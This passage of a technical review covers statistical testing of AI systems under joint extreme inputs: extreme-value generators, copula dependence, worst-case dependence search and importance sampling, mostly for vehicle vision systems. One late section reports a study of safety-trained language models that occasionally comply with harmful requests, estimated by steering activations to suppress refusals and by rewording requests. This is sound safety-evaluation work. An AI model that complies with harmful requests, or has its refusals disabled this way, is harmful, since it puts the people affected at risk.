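The remedies published between 2021 and 2024 mostly improved the marginals or the noise. evtGAN fits an extreme-value distribution to each variable, converts the data to percentiles and trains a GAN on the dependence that remains. COMET Flows takes a similar approach, using generalised Pareto tails and a normalising flow, a network that transforms noise through reversible steps. ExGAN lets the user specify how extreme each generated sample should be. Other researchers replaced the normal noise in GANs and diffusion models with heavy-tailed noise.

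These changes let a generator produce individual readings more extreme than any in the data. Engelke and colleagues point out that learning the copula with a flexible network does not guarantee the right dependence between extremes, and that heavy-tailed noise improves the joint tail only to some extent. More recent generators therefore often learn directions separately from sizes, as SSGEN does, or include dependence between extremes in training.

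*Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with DeepX-GAN, which generates 30-day sequences of temperature maps. For each pair of locations, the method estimates from the data how often one is extremely hot when the other is. It then gives each location extra information from places that tend to be extreme at the same time. The network that distinguishes generated maps from real ones receives the result as an additional input, which makes it easier to detect when the generator puts extremes together in the wrong places.

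Liu and colleagues report that DeepX-GAN outperformed a version without this feature. In their example sequences, DeepX-GAN's heat anomalies formed connected regions that lasted for several days, while the simpler model's were more diffuse. They show only one sequence from each model, so the statistical comparison with withheld data is the stronger test.

Ma and colleagues extend XVAE, a 2023 variational autoencoder for extremes. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses normally distributed hidden variables. In XVAE, the hidden variables can have heavy or light tails, and each one affects only a group of neighbouring locations. A very large value of a heavy-tailed hidden variable makes all the locations in its group extreme together. Locations that share no hidden variable are much less likely to be extreme together. The model can therefore have λ above zero for neighbours and λ = 0 for distant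 locations.

The new version also lets the dependence change with outside conditions. Ma and colleagues use an index of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. For a driving log, the condition might be the season, since glare and rain may coincide more often in winter. They report that, in simulations with known dependence, the model reproduced the maps accurately and recovered how the dependence varied over space and time.

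They then applied it to monthly maxima of a fire-weather index in eastern Australia from 2014 to 2024. This gives at most 132 months of data, and the true dependence is unknown, so the accuracy claims rest mainly on the simulations. The maxima at two locations may also come from different days of the same month.

### Checking a generator

The most direct check is to train the generator on a small part of a long log and compare its joint extremes with those in the rest. Liu and colleagues did this with a 1,000-year climate simulation. They set aside 660 years for testing, trained on a 36-year stretch of the remainder, and repeated the training with six different stretches. They compared how hot the hottest years were, how large an area was extreme at once, and how often each pair of locations was extreme together.

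In a stable climate, the chance that a given year breaks a 36-year record is 1/37, so the withheld period contains about 18 record-breaking years for each location. That is enough to detect a large error in how often records are broken, but not a small one. Because the reference data come from a simulation, the test shows whether DeepX-GAN reproduces that climate model, not whether the climate model's heatwaves are realistic.

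A fleet operator with 100,000 frames could use the same design by training on 10,000 and testing on 90,000. At the 99.9% quantile, the test set would have 90 exceedances per input. If χ(0.999) is 0.25, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.046 with independent frames, and larger if extreme frames come in runs. The operator should split by whole drives, so that frames from the same storm don't end up in both sets. Liu and colleagues' samples aren't independent either. They trained their model for real weather on 2,268 sequences, but these overlap heavily and come from only 36 summers, which contain about 110 separate 30-day periods.

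Choosing the training drives at random avoids putting an artificial upper limit on the training distribution. Removing the most extreme frames to see whether the generator recreates them would impose such a limit, and would penalise a good generator for learning it.

How accurate a generator appears depends on the measure used. In the SSGEN experiment, all three methods estimated how concentrated the losses were with a median error below 1%, including the t copula, whose median error for the losses themselves was 47%. A comparison over all the data can also mislead, because ordinary records dominate it. A tester should compare χ(u) at several thresholds, the probabilities for important groups of three or more inputs, and the directions of extreme records. If the directions in the top 1% of the log differ clearly from those in the next 4%, size and direction are not yet independent, and an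 SSGEN-style generator needs a higher threshold.

The Copula-Stein Discrepancy is a more formal measure. Stein discrepancies compare a sample with a model whose density has a known formula, and this version does so for the copula. It could check generated data against a particular Clayton or Gumbel copula. It does not test whether that copula is right for the real inputs, so the comparison with withheld extremes is still necessary.

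Generating more cases does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the log. SSGEN can turn 100 extreme records into a million new ones, but its estimate of how often glare and rain occur together still depends on those 100. Similarly, each of the roughly 50 cases from Deo's generator is a stretched version of one real record. To get an interval that reflects this uncertainty, the tester should resample the log, retrain the generator on each resample and see how much the results vary.

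None of these checks can test a generator beyond the most extreme withheld data. Engelke and colleagues explain that ordinary cross-validation cannot work there, because the region of interest has few or no observations by definition. Two generators can both fit every withheld frame and still differ at the next, more extreme level. Engelke and colleagues recommend judging new methods mainly by theory, because it shows which assumptions the extrapolation needs. The tester then has to decide whether those assumptions suit the inputs.

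### Inputs that are bounded or light-tailed

Many inputs to AI systems have an upper limit, so they do not have heavy tails. An 8-bit pixel value cannot exceed 255, fog opacity cannot exceed 1, and dirt cannot cover more than 100% of a lens. Applying SSGEN directly to such inputs would produce impossible cases. For example, doubling a pixel value of 200 gives 400, which the image file would store as 255, so many different "extreme" cases would become the same white pixel. Deo's generator works with lighter tails but still assumes that inputs have no upper limit, so it could stretch 60% lens coverage to 120%.

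Inputs with light tails but no upper limit cause a less obvious error. Suppose two independent inputs have exponential distributions, and SSGEN learns from the 5% of records with the largest sums. The estimated tail index would be about 4.9. The generator would produce about twice as many records as it should above twice the threshold, and more than 20 times as many above three times the threshold. Direction and size are independent in this example, so the whole error comes from using a Pareto distribution for the sizes.

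Rescaling fixes both problems if the marginal models are good. On the 1/(1 − percentile) scale, every continuous input has a power-law tail with s = 1. A generated value of 2,000 for lens dirt corresponds to its 99.95% quantile, which is a physically possible amount below 100%. A generalised Pareto distribution with a negative shape parameter has an upper limit, although a few dozen exceedances may be too few to estimate that limit accurately. Tied readings from a saturated sensor remain a problem.

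For images, generating the conditions makes more sense than generating the pixels. The generator would produce joint values for glare, rain and lens dirt, and a simulator would apply them to a photograph. This replaces thousands of bounded pixel values with a few inputs whose tails the tester can measure, but it relies on the simulator to reproduce the effects of those conditions accurately.

Rescaling does not change the copula, so it cannot help when λ = 0. For such inputs, each limiting direction on the rescaled axes lies along a single input's axis, and Engelke and colleagues note that the theory behind generators like SSGEN is then uninformative. At a practical threshold, the training data will still contain some joint extremes, and the generator will keep producing them at the same rate farther into the tail, where they should become rarer. The angular-radial models described earlier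 can avoid this because they give each direction its own tail. Since many environmental inputs appear to have λ = 0, these models may be a better starting point than SSGEN for glare and rain.

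## Testing when the dependence between inputs is unknown

A fleet operator may have good data on glare and on rain without knowing how often they coincide. For example, the cameras might log glare in every frame, while the only rain records are daily ones from a weather service. The operator then has two good marginal distributions but no joint observations of extremes to fit a copula to. A more careful approach than simply assuming independence is to find the highest failure rate possible under any dependence that fits the marginals.

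For two inputs, this takes only a little arithmetic. Take the earlier invented model, which fails on 5% of frames with one extreme and 60% of frames with both. In a million frames, glare and rain each exceed their 99% quantiles in 10,000. If J frames have both, then 20,000 − 2J have exactly one, and the number of failures is

0.6J + 0.05(20,000 − 2J) = 1,000 + 0.5J.

J can be anything from 0 (the extremes never coincide) to 10,000 (they always do), so the model fails on between 1,000 and 6,000 of these frames. If the extremes are independent, it fails on 1,050, which is close to the minimum.

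### Searching for the worst copula

Structural engineers often don't know the dependence between their inputs either, because they measure the strength of a material in one experiment and the load on it in another. In *Detecting and modeling critical dependence structures between random inputs of computer models* (2020), Benoumechiara, Bousquet and colleagues start from a computer model that turns several uncertain inputs into one number, such as a safety margin. They keep the marginals fixed and look for the dependence that minimizes a low quantile of that number.

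Ideally the search would cover every joint distribution with the right marginals. Benoumechiara and colleagues point out that this is an optimal transport problem, which mathematicians understand well for two inputs and less well for more. With two inputs at a few levels each, a tester can find the highest possible failure rate exactly. The tester measures the failure rate at every combination of levels, then finds the share of frames in each combination that gives the most failures while keeping the total share at each level of glare and rain at its measured value. The second step is a linear programme, which standard software solves without running the AI model again.

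For continuous inputs, the paper searches within standard copula families and measures the strength of dependence with Kendall's tau (τ). For two frames picked at random, τ is the probability that the one with more glare also has more rain, minus the probability that it has less. It runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). For each value of τ on a grid, the method simulates inputs from the matching copula, runs the computer model on them and records the output quantile. The lowest quantile on the grid is the estimate of the worst case. Benoumechiara and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, this estimate approaches the true minimum for the chosen copula families as the samples grow and the grid gets finer. A copula outside those families could still give a lower quantile.

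### When moving together is not the worst case

Skipping the search and assuming that every input peaks at once can be badly wrong when the effects of two inputs offset each other. For instance, darkness lowers the brightness of an image and overexposure raises it. Suppose both have standard normal distributions, the net change in brightness is overexposure minus darkness, and a model fails if the net change is more than 3 in either direction.

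| How the two inputs move | Images that fail |
|---|---|
| Always together | 0% |
| Independently | 3.4% |
| Always in opposite directions | 13.4% |

When the inputs always move together, joint extremes are as common as they can be, and the model never fails. The images that cause failures combine strong overexposure with very little darkness, or the reverse.

A flood model in the 2020 paper behaves similarly. The water level is higher when the flow is high and lower when water moves easily over the riverbed. The margin between the water and the top of the dike is therefore smallest when high flow always comes with a riverbed that slows the water (τ = −1).

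The worst case can also lie between the extremes of dependence. For one invented function of two inputs, the output quantile was lowest at a τ of about 0.5, and the Gaussian copula gave a lower value than the three tail-dependent families in the comparison. A tester who tried only inputs that always move together, always move in opposite directions, or are independent would have missed this worst case.

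### Many inputs

With ten inputs, trying just three values of τ for each of the 45 pairs would take 3⁴⁵ settings, or about 3 × 10²¹. Benoumechiara and colleagues instead use a vine copula and search greedily. They start with every pair independent, try making each pair dependent in turn, and keep the one that lowers the output quantile most. They then repeat this with the remaining pairs, readjusting the pairs already chosen each time. The search stops when adding another pair brings no improvement or the budget runs out. The method relies on only a few pairs having much influence.

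In a test with ten inputs, a grid search over 6,000 settings performed so poorly that the lowest quantile it found was above the quantile for independent inputs. The greedy search found a quantile below the independent one with its first pair of inputs. In a separate test with six inputs, mixing Gaussian and Clayton copulas gave a worse case than using either family alone.

The main application is an industrial component that has to survive an accident. The computer model calculates the ratio of the component's resistance to the stress on it, and the critical limit is 1. The model's six inputs form 15 pairs, and the engineers knew the dependence of only two. With the other 13 treated as independent, the 1% quantile of the ratio was about 1.8. A grid search found a dependence that lowered it to about 1.2, and the greedy search reached about 1.1 by changing only four pairs.

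Assuming independence therefore made the 1% quantile appear to be 0.8 above the limit, when it could be as little as 0.1 above. Even in the worst case found, the quantile stays above the limit, so fewer than 1% of the simulated accidents would cross it. But the search used only Gaussian copulas for the 13 unknown pairs. Copulas with tail dependence might have lowered the ratio further, as they did for the flood model at intermediate values of τ.

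The greedy search still takes many model runs. With ten inputs and ten settings per pair, choosing the first pair takes 450 estimates of the quantile, or nine million runs at the industrial study's 20,000 runs per estimate. A tester can reduce this number by running the model on one broad sample and reweighting the results for each copula, since the output for a given input doesn't depend on how common that input is. Reweighting becomes unreliable if the sample has few cases where the new copula puts most of its weight.

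### Trying several tail copulas

A tester who has some idea of the overall dependence can simulate from several copulas that match it but have different tails. The five copulas below all have τ = 1/3. The last column applies the invented failure rates of 5% and 60% to the extremes at the 99% quantile. All numbers are per million frames.

| Copula | Joint extremes, 99% quantile | Joint extremes, 99.9% quantile | Failures on extreme frames |
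|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 200 | 2 | 1,100 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 1,290 | 54 | 1,650 |
| t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 2,880 | 263 | 2,440 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 4,170 | 413 | 3,090 |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 1 | 5,030 | 500 | 3,510 |

The number of failures varies by a factor of three across the five copulas, even though τ is the same for all of them. If the system is acceptable under all five, the tester has a stronger result than a test assuming independence could give, but not a guarantee. The top 1% of frames affects τ so little that another copula could make every extreme coincide and still have τ = 1/3. The maximum of 6,000 failures therefore remains possible.

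### Bounds for a misspecified tail model

Sometimes there are enough joint extremes to fit a model of the dependence, but too few to trust it. *Robust Bounds in Multivariate Extremes* (Engelke and Ivanovs, 2017) calculates how much a tail probability could change if the fitted dependence is somewhat wrong. It assumes that the marginals are right and the threshold is high enough for the limiting theory to hold.

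Let Y be the first input's share of the two inputs' sum in an extreme record, with both inputs on the 1/(1 − percentile) scale, as in the earlier plots of the angular distribution. The mean of Y must be 1/2 because both inputs have the same scale. Let X be the larger of Y and 1 − Y. For u close to 1, the probability that at least one input exceeds its u-quantile is about 2(1 − u) times the mean of X.

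Engelke and Ivanovs then consider every angular distribution within a distance δ of the fitted one that still has a mean of 1/2. By default, δ measures the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the new density to the fitted one. Across all these distributions, E[X] stays within

E[X] ± √(δ · var(X) · (1 − corr(X, Y)²)),

where the average, variance and correlation come from the fitted model. This simple formula can be slightly too wide, but the exact limits require solving a system of equations.

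Suppose the fitted model spreads Y evenly between 0 and 1. Then X has mean 0.75, variance 1/48 and zero correlation with Y. At the 99.9% quantile, each input is extreme in 1,000 frames per million and at least one is extreme in 1,500, so both are extreme in 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 500. With δ = 0.05, the number of frames where at least one is extreme could be anywhere from 1,435 to 1,565, so the number where both are extreme could be anywhere from 435 to 565. With δ = 0.34, the range for both is 332 to 668.

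Both values of δ are realistic because they come from the paper's experiments. Engelke and Ivanovs simulated data from a known distribution, kept the 500 most extreme records, fitted a model and estimated δ by comparing the model with those records. In one experiment, they fitted a symmetric model to asymmetric data. The 95% bootstrap intervals were narrow and missed the true values over most of the range, because resampling measures the uncertainty within a model, not the error from choosing the wrong one. The wider robust bounds contained the true values over the whole range.

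The method cannot correct a tester's wrong conclusion that λ = 0. The fitted Y is then always 0 or 1, so X is always 1 and has no variance. With the default distance, the bounds have zero width for any δ and still rule out tail dependence. A tester with few extremes should therefore start from a fitted model with λ above zero.

### Learning the worst noise for an image classifier

In image testing, probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier stays correct when a tester adds random noise to an image. The tester has to choose the noise distribution, and common choices such as Gaussian or uniform noise may not match the noise from any real camera. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a more cautious score, the lowest such probability over a set of allowed noise distributions.

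To estimate it, they train a mixture of normal distributions to produce noise that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. The mixture generates a small noise pattern, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit, which is 16 out of 255 (about 6% of the range) in the main experiment.

The table shows four of the 12 combinations of classifier and image set. Each figure is the share of test images that the classifier gets right both with and without noise.

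| Classifier and image set | Learned noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 92.2% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 75.4% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.2% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 92.1% |

In all 12 comparisons, the score was lower with learned noise than with fixed noise, by 5.4 to 42.0 percentage points. The difference depends heavily on the budget. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the gap between learned and uniform noise was 21.0 points at a budget of 16 and 2.9 points at a budget of 4.

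These gaps cannot be attributed to dependence between pixels, because the search does not fix the marginals and so can also make large changes more common. One plot shows that the learned noise put more of its probability away from zero. Wang and colleagues found little correlation across dimensions for one randomly chosen image, but this is hard to interpret because they first applied principal component analysis, which is designed to find uncorrelated directions. The smooth enlargement also makes neighbouring pixels dependent. A tester could isolate the effect of dependence by generating many noise patterns for one image, then shuffling each pixel's values separately across the patterns, which would keep the marginals and remove the dependence.

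The scores are not true minimums either. Noise that can depend on both the image and its label includes noise that depends only on the label, so searching over it should give a score at least as low. But for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the search reached 76.3% using both and 64.9% using the label alone, so the search using both had clearly not found the worst distribution. Without the enlargement step, its score fell to 51.8%, although training was very unstable.

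### How far the data would have to shift

An earlier method, from *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024), measures how little the data would have to change to raise a model's average loss to a level chosen in advance as failure. The change can alter a record, such as by adding glare to a frame, or give it more weight, as if frames like it had become more common. Each kind of change has its own penalty, and the stability score is the smallest total penalty at which the loss reaches the chosen level.

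They illustrate this with a simple classifier on 200 points in two classes, changing the data to raise its loss from 0.1 to 0.5. With only reweighting allowed, the weight concentrated on a few points near the class boundary. With only alterations allowed, many points had to move a long way. Allowing both gave moderate changes spread over more points.

Altering records can add joint extremes to a log that has none, but reweighting and resampling cannot. Blanchet and colleagues also describe a version that changes one feature at a time, which misses joint extremes just as a single-axis test does. A tester could adapt it to let glare and rain change together while everything else stays fixed.

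If the loss only records whether each answer is right or wrong, and the method can only reweight, every failure gets the same extra weight. Two models with the same error rate then get the same score, even if one fails mostly on joint extremes and the other fails at random. A graded loss, such as the cross-entropy in the example, avoids this by giving more weight to worse errors.

### Whether the worst case is plausible

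The obvious objection is that nobody will ever meet the worst case. A search might pair the year's heaviest rain with its most blinding sun simply because that combination breaks the model. The objection matters only when a system fails. If it passes under the worst dependence that the marginals allow, it also passes under the real one, however implausible the worst one is. (This requires a search that really found the worst, which none of the approximate searches can guarantee.)

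Fixed marginals constrain the search strongly, because it cannot make heavy rain more common than it is. Benoumechiara and colleagues add expert limits on τ for each pair, and they recommend keeping inputs independent where physics implies it, as with the load on a component and the toughness of its material. They admit that experts can often say only whether a relationship is positive or negative, or weak or strong. Such limits rule out many unrealistic copulas, but they do little to constrain how inputs depend on each other in the top 1% of frames.

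The learned noise is much easier to challenge. Wang and colleagues prove that if every distribution within the budget is allowed, their score equals the score under a worst-case attack, because the noise can always be the single most damaging change. In their experiments, a strong attack left almost no images correctly classified. ResNet18's score of 76.3% is higher only because the mixture and the training procedure restrict the search, and neither restriction comes from measurements of real cameras.

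The budget can also exclude plausible damage. In seven of the 12 combinations, motion blur at the mildest severity lowered accuracy more than the learned noise did. The worst noise within a small budget can therefore be unrealistic and still lower accuracy less than ordinary motion blur.

Blanchet and colleagues control plausibility through penalties for altering and reweighting records, but the tester must choose those penalties. A stability score of 0.3 has no natural meaning in terms of weather. The score is more useful for comparing two models under the same penalties than for deciding whether one of them is safe.

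When a system fails only under the worst dependence, the search shows what to measure next. In the industrial study, changing the dependence in four of the 13 unknown pairs removed most of the safety margin, so the engineers could start by measuring the two inputs in each of those pairs together. A fleet operator whose result depends on glare and rain could fit rain gauges to some of its cars and count how often the two extremes coincide.

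## Running the test and estimating the failure rate

The operator can fit a dependence model once some of its cars have recorded glare and rain together, and can then use the model to choose test cases. The model determines how often each combination of glare and rain appears in the test and how much each result counts towards the failure rate.

### From a dependence model to test cases

The procedure has six steps:

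1. Draw a set of dependent percentiles from the copula, one for each input.
2. Use each input's marginal distribution to turn its percentile into a physical value, then find the matching severity setting.
3. Apply the perturbations to a clean case in a fixed, written order.
4. Check that the case still has a correct answer, and that it is the same one as before.
5. Run the system and record whether it passes.
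6. Weight each result by how common such a case is in use.

*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two steps to generate braking scenarios for automated driving.

For the first step, Cheng, Fuh and Pang (2025), in *Efficient importance sampling for copula models*, describe a method that works for most copulas. The tester draws a percentile for glare, then draws one for rain from its distribution given that much glare. With a survival Clayton copula, this takes one formula. Let e₁ be the share of frames with more glare than the drawn value, and let v be a random number between 0 and 1. The share of frames with more rain is then

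e₂ = [(v^(−θ/(1+θ)) − 1) · e₁^(−θ) + 1]^(−1/θ).

Suppose θ is 0.5 and glare is at its 99% quantile, so e₁ is 0.01. If v is 0.5, e₂ is 0.077, which puts rain at its 92.3% quantile. If v is 0.1, rain is at its 99.4% quantile. If the inputs were independent, the same values of v would put rain at its 50% and 90% quantiles. This method becomes awkward with ten inputs because each input needs its own conditional distribution. With a Gaussian or t copula, drawing all ten correlated values at once is easier.

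The second step is easy to get wrong because many toolkits number their severities from 1 to 5 without physical units. For example, rain's 99.4% quantile might be 15 millimetres an hour. If real rain at that rate looks like severity 3 and the tester uses severity 5, the system will seem to fail more often than it does.

The order in which the third step applies the effects can change the image. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 out of 255, glare adds 100, and dirt on the lens blocks half the light. Adding the glare first and capping the result gives 255, which the dirt cuts to 128. Applying the dirt first gives 100, which the glare raises to 200. In a real camera, the light from the scene and the glare both pass through the dirt, so the correct value is half of 300, or 150. It is therefore sensible to apply the effects in the order the light meets them, from the weather to the lens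 to the sensor, and to cap the brightness only at the sensor.

The clean case also has to suit the conditions, since no camera would record low-sun glare in a night scene.

For the fourth step, people can check a sample of the joint extremes. Suppose the system fails on 400 of 1,000 such frames, including all 300 in which nobody can read the sign. The failure rate on readable frames is then 100/700, or 14%, instead of 40%. Both rates are useful. The 14% describes the vision model, but a car still has to do something sensible when the sign is unreadable. The correct answer for those frames is "slow down" instead of "stop sign", and the tester should score them accordingly.

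### When dependence changes the failure rate

A hypothetical system fails on 0.01% of frames where neither glare nor rain is extreme, 0.1% of those where one is, and 40% of those where both are. Each input exceeds its 99% quantile in 1% of frames. The table gives the expected results for a million frames.

| Extreme inputs | Frames, independent | Failures | Frames, χ(0.99) = 0.25 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
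| Neither | 980,100 | 98 | 982,500 | 98 |
| One | 19,800 | 20 | 15,000 | 15 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 158 | 1,000,000 | 1,113 |

The overall failure rate is about 0.016% if the two inputs are independent and 0.111% if χ(0.99) is 0.25. In the second case, a tester who drew the inputs independently would approve a system that fails about seven times as often as estimated.

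Suppose a second system fails on 2% of ordinary frames, 5% of frames with one extreme and the same 40% of frames with both. Its overall failure rate rises only from 2.06% to 2.14%, because most of its failures occur on ordinary frames.

A formula covers both cases. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates with no extreme, one and two, the overall rate is

p₀ + 2(1 − u)(p₁ − p₀) + χ(u)(1 − u)(p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀).

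Only the last term depends on χ(u). That term is zero when the effects of the two extremes add up, because then p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀. It is large relative to the other terms when the system rarely fails in ordinary conditions but often fails when both inputs are extreme. Dependence is therefore likely to matter most for mature systems, whose developers have fixed most of the ordinary failures.

However, moving from independence to χ(0.99) = 0.25 adds a similar number of failures for both systems, 955 per million frames for the first and 768 for the second. If a failure in glare and rain is more likely to cause a crash than an ordinary one, the second operator should care about those 768 even though the overall rate barely changes.

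### Oversampling joint extremes

Drawing test cases at their natural frequency wastes most of the test runs. With χ(0.99) at 0.25, 10,000 random frames contain about 25 joint extremes, and the first system fails on about 11 of the 10,000 frames. The standard error is about 30% of the failure rate. Reducing it to 10% would take about 90,000 runs.

Importance sampling includes the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for it. The estimate of the failure rate P from n test cases is

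P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here f(x) is 1 if the system fails on case x and 0 if it passes, p(x) is how common the case is in use, and q(x) is how common it is in the test. A case that the test includes 40 times too often counts for a fortieth. On average the estimate is correct, provided that every case on which the system can fail has some chance of being in the test. Its variance is

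Var(P̂) = (1/n) · (E_q[w(x)² · f(x)] − P²),

where E_q is the average over the test's own distribution. The variance is large if some failures have large weights, which happens when the test undersamples a kind of case that can fail. In theory the best test would contain only failures, in proportion to how common they are, and the variance would be zero. But a tester who could build that test would already know where the system fails.

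A simpler design reserves a share a of the runs for joint extremes and draws the rest at their natural frequency. The tester can get the joint extremes by drawing from the copula and keeping only the cases where both inputs exceed their thresholds. This takes about 400 draws per case, but drawing random numbers takes almost no time compared with running the system. If joint extremes make up a share J of real frames, each one has a weight of 1/(1 − a + a/J), and every other frame has a weight of 1/(1 − a). The table shows the results for the first system with 10,000 runs.

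| Share reserved for joint extremes | Joint extremes in the test | Their weight | Weight of other frames | Standard error, relative to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,020 | 0.024 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50% | 5,010 | 0.005 | 2 | 14% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 0.003 | 10 | 30% |

Reserving 10% of the runs for joint extremes is close to the best choice and gives an estimate about as precise as 75,000 ordinary runs would. Reserving 90% is no better than random sampling, because it leaves only about 1,000 frames drawn at their natural frequency. The test then has an 89% chance of finding no failures outside the joint extremes. If it does find one, that failure's weight of 10 adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, roughly doubling it.

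*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the risk-assurance company DNV, calls this kind of design a defensive mixture. The ordinary runs protect the estimate if the tester has targeted the wrong region.

Other methods target the extremes more precisely. *An importance sampling approach for copula models in insurance* (Arbenz, Cambou and Hofert, 2014) oversamples cases in which at least one input is large, which cuts the variance by a factor of 10 to 30 in an insurance example. Cheng, Fuh and Pang rewrite the copula in terms of simpler random numbers and shift those towards their upper ends. For a uniform number v, the shifted density is θe^(θv)/(e^θ − 1), where θ now sets the strength of the shift. With θ = 10, v exceeds 0.99 in 9.5% of draws instead of 1%. They choose the shift that minimizes the variance for a particular event, but testers can rarely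 define an AI system's failures as an event in advance. DNV fits a statistical model to early test runs to learn the boundary between passing and failing, and uses it to help choose where to test next.

A system can also fail in several unrelated ways, such as in glare with rain and in fog at night. For autonomous vehicles, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a mixture distribution with one component for each of the most likely dangerous scenarios, so that the test covers all of them.

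### What a wrong dependence model does to the weights

The weight p(x)/q(x) depends on how common each combination is, which the tester gets from the dependence model. Suppose the tester reserves 10% of 10,000 runs for joint extremes but assumes that glare and rain are independent. About 1,000 runs are still joint extremes, and the system still fails on 40% of them. But each one gets a weight about 25 times too small, so the estimate comes out near 0.016%, with a standard error of about 0.011 percentage points. The true rate of 0.111% is more than eight standard errors away, and more runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias.

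The defensive mixture doesn't help here if the "ordinary" runs also come from the wrong model. It would help if they were real frames from the fleet, because 9,000 of them would contain about 22 joint extremes, whereas the independence model predicts about one.

The next table shows how the first system's estimated failure rate changes with the assumed dependence. The two copulas are the ones matched at the 95% quantile in the earlier comparison.

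| Assumed dependence | Joint extremes per million frames | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never extreme together | 0 | 0.012% |
| Independent | 100 | 0.016% |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.636 | 2,130 | 0.097% |
| χ(0.99) = 0.25 | 2,500 | 0.111% |
| t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 2,880 | 0.126% |
| Always extreme together | 10,000 | 0.410% |

Here the choice between the two copulas matters much less than whether the tester models dependence at all. This would change if the system failed only when both inputs exceeded their 99.9% quantiles, where the t copula produces 2.3 times as many joint extremes as the Gaussian copula.

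Even if the model is of the right type, its parameters have to be estimated from a limited log. For the earlier log of 10,000 records, the 95% interval for χ(0.99) was about 0.17 to 0.33, which implies a failure rate between 0.08% and 0.14%. More test runs would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the size of the log.

If the tester draws cases from a light-tailed copula, such as the Gaussian, and reweights them to match a t copula, the weights grow without limit towards the corner where both inputs are most extreme, so one failure there can account for most of the estimated failure rate.

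### Putting an upper limit on the failure rate

A safety case usually needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as an estimate. In ordinary random testing, about 30,000 passes with no failures give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. Weighted results need a different method, because the sample might have missed a few failures with large weights.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which combines the observed variance with a penalty that grows with the largest possible result. The limit therefore depends on the largest weight. Under a standard form of the inequality, with 10,000 runs on the first system, the 95% upper limit is about 0.24% if 10% of the runs are reserved for joint extremes and about 1.1% if 90% are. The true rate is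 0.111% in both cases.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method in simulation on an adaptive cruise control that has to brake safely behind another car and, according to DNV, on a drone that has to stay within a range of heights. For both, the method gave tighter confidence limits than ordinary sampling. But DNV points out that the guarantee holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating distribution are good enough. A 99.9% confidence limit accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for errors in the assumed distribution, such as a copula that makes joint extremes 25 times too rare.

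### Rare outputs from language models

Importance sampling has recently worked well on a related problem in AI safety. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

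To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by p(x)/q(x). They also mixed in some of the original model's word probabilities so that the unsafe version could still give any answer the original could. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

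The smallest estimates are harder to trust. They were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain about one harmful answer if the probability were 1 in 10,000 and almost certainly none if it were 1 in a billion. Another model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes affect both the estimates and the samples used to check them.

This work samples rare outputs for a fixed input, not joint extreme inputs, so its importance weights are much easier to calculate. A language model assigns a probability to every answer, and anyone with access to the model's parameters can compute that probability, p(x), exactly. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how often glare and heavy rain occur together.

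The estimated failure rate still depends heavily on the inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests also predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. However, if the rewordings were split at random, nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups, making this a fairly easy test of prediction for unseen requests.

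A tester could combine the two approaches by drawing unusual combinations of input conditions from a dependence model, then using this method to estimate the probability that each one leads to a harmful answer.

### The closest existing work

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a model with tail dependence to real operating data, drawn perturbations from it and run an AI system on them. The closest work is in validating automated driving, where the inputs are usually speeds and distances rather than image damage.

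Reichenbächer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Most and colleagues that used a Gaussian copula in the safety assessment of driver-assistance systems. Its title also mentions importance sampling, so the study may come closest to the whole procedure. But a Gaussian copula would underestimate the probability of joint extremes if the real inputs were asymptotically dependent.

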